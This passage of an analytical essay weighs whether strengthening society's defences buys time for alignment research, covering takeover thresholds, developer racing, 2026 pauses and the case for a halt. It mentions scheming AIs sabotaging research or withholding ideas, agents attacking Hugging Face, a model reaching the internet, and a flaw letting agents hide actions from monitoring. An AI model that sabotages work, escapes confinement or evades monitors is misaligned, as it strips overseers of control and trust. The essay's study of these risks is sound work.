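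The AIs might also sabotage the research or withhold their best ideas. Carlsmith thinks developers whose AIs are scheming should first look for a different plan, such as holding back. If they use the AIs anyway, he would limit them to work that people can check very reliably, block their ways of escaping or manipulating people, and treat the arrangement as temporary. Hardening helps block those routes, but it can't show whether the AIs are doing the research honestly.

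Alignment research also faces more ordinary obstacles. The field is young, with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train an AI on. Companies may also give the research too few staff and too little computing power. Eight months of study time would help much less if a company used nearly all its machines to build the next model.

### Would developers spend the gain on speed?

A safer world might encourage AI developers to go faster. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt protected took more risks. Most later studies found a much smaller effect. AI developers may have stronger reasons than drivers to take more risks in response to added safety, since a company that goes slowly can lose customers and investors to a faster one.

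Suppose today's best AIs are two doublings below the takeover threshold, and hardening raises the threshold by another two.

| | Months to old threshold | Study time (months) | Months until an AI could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening, doubling every four months | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Hardening, same pace | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Hardening, doubling every three months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Hardening, doubling every two months | 4 | 4 | 8 |

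If developers double their pace, AI becomes able to take over on the same date as it would have without hardening. Researchers can still spend four of the eight months studying AIs that would otherwise have been too dangerous. But they lose four months of work on weaker AIs, and the defences have to be ready in four months instead of eight.

Developers and their customers could also use up the gain without speeding up training. If companies trust the defences enough to let AIs run their payments, factories and networks, the threshold of ability an AI needs to take over comes back down. If this wider use cancels one of the two doublings, the study time halves.

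#### What developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If competition can make a company with a reputation for caution give up such a promise, it could also make developers use up whatever time hardening gained. This evidence is indirect, because Anthropic's change did not follow a sudden improvement in the world's defences.

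Incidents in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got limited access to the internet.

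That last pause took less than two weeks. OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

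This is fairly close to what the objection predicts, since OpenAI used its better security to resume training. But the improvement was in confinement, and training with better security is still safer than training without it.

The pauses also followed failures that were hard to ignore. If Hugging Face's defences had quietly blocked the agents, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover what its agents were doing, and might not have paused at all. So better defences could prevent some of the failures that make developers slow down. To avoid this, developers would have to hear about blocked attacks too, and treat them almost as seriously as successful ones.

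#### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026) listed the obstacles to slowing down in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, including competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump.

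On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and better protect the weights (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). It will wait longer if that work isn't good enough by then. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. No incident prompted the decision, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are due to join them.

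Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between finishing a leading model and using it to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams can use the model during the wait. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a research cycle takes two months, 14 days covers about a quarter of a cycle, and 60 to 90 days would cover one to one and a half.

These steps count against the objection, because the company gave up some speed before anything visibly went wrong with the new model. But outsiders can't easily check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, with Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*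 notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic competes at the frontier partly to show rivals that responsible practices are possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages those rivals to race to superintelligence. A developer known for surviving its mistakes thanks to strong defences might have the same effect.

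OpenAI's leaders published a proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. That would directly protect time for alignment research, because developers could not rush ahead as soon as the defences improved. But Ya Libnan reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, dismissed Amodei's plan as rules that large companies could afford and start-ups couldn't.

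The events of 2026 offer some evidence about whether developers would respond to hardening by moving faster, but they are not a test of it. Incidents, rivals, politics and Anthropic's stock market listing all affected the companies' decisions, and nobody improved the world's defences by a known amount and then watched how developers responded. Still, OpenAI slowed down when something alarmed it and started again once it thought it had fixed the problem. If developers likewise take hardening as a reason to speed up, much of the time it gains for alignment research will be lost unless a law or an agreement also limits their pace.

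### Hardening or a halt?

MIRI wants much more time than hardening could provide. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, reports in a later essay that Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people should attempt technical alignment at humanity's current level of intelligence. They would halt AI development, find ways to enhance human intelligence, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade.

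If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, another eight months with a more capable AI would increase the danger without giving researchers much chance of success. But Carlsmith thinks technical work could make a real difference in many scenarios, with or without a long halt, and that the most important use of extra time is to make automated alignment researchers safe and effective.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also argues for a pause. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate that agreement. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to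 race, and then as slowly as America could without losing. He estimates that eight months of study time would be useful but nowhere near enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks developers can make it safe if they make the right choices.

#### Carlsmith's case for restraint

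Carlsmith starts from the possibility that humanity will die, or permanently lose control, unless it slows AI development. He argues that anyone who accepts that this is realistic but opposes slowing down in all circumstances is in effect planning to die if it turns out to be true. But he doesn't conclude that every delay is worthwhile, because delaying safe superintelligence also delays its benefits, and some other disaster might destroy civilisation in the meantime.

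Carlsmith puts the risk of such a disaster at very roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk completely, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. About 0.75 per cent of people alive today die each year, and counting those deaths raises the required reduction to between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

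A halt would be hard to maintain for decades. Governments can watch chip factories and large data centres, but it is much harder to stop people from inventing better training methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a halt, because researchers would have fewer machines for experiments, or faster if AIs did much of the research.

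Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could probably keep world-ending AI from being built for at least a few years. Even two years would be three times the eight months in the illustration. But if developers stopped before reaching the old threshold, researchers would spend those years on weaker AIs.

Countries may also find it easier to agree than people assume. In Carlsmith's example, a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the government has good reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing would raise the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent, so the government may well prefer to hold back. Both countries can therefore settle on restraint, as long as both believe in the danger and each expects the other to hold back.

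He also worries that enforcing an international halt could put dangerous amounts of power in the hands of one country or project, and that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. If inspectors had to approve each new model, they might need to see how it worked, and each country would fear that the inspectors would pass its secrets to the others.

#### Why the two policies may help each other

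Some defences, such as spare transformers and new industrial equipment, take years to build, and AI developers are unlikely to leave that much time. A slowdown in AI development would provide some of the time needed.

Each improvement in the defences also gives researchers more study time when development is slower. If doublings took eight months instead of four, raising the threshold by two doublings would give researchers 16 months instead of eight.

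Hardening makes it less dangerous to wait. Suppose each year of a halt lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.3 percentage points. If other existential risks are 0.1 per cent a year, the halt is worthwhile. If published models make engineered pandemics easier to cause and raise those other risks to 0.5 per cent, waiting adds more risk than it removes. If better vaccines, air filters and DNA screening then lower them to 0.2 per cent, the halt is worthwhile again. Carlsmith makes the same general point, and fears that biological risk will rise as AI spreads dangerous abilities.

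A country that felt safe in second place could also investigate signs that another was breaking the agreement before it abandoned the halt itself.

Anthropic combined the two policies on a small scale in 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. Part of that delay gave the organisations in Project Glasswing their head start.

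A halt could also reduce the study time that hardening provides if governments stopped large training runs but not research into better methods. If the computing needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, after two years the same machines could do the work of eight times as many. When the halt ended, a developer might jump past both the old threshold and the new one in a single training run, and nobody would get to study the AIs in between. Carlsmith prefers continued restraint to one long pause followed by a race. At every stage, a developer would have to meet certain standards before building a more capable system.
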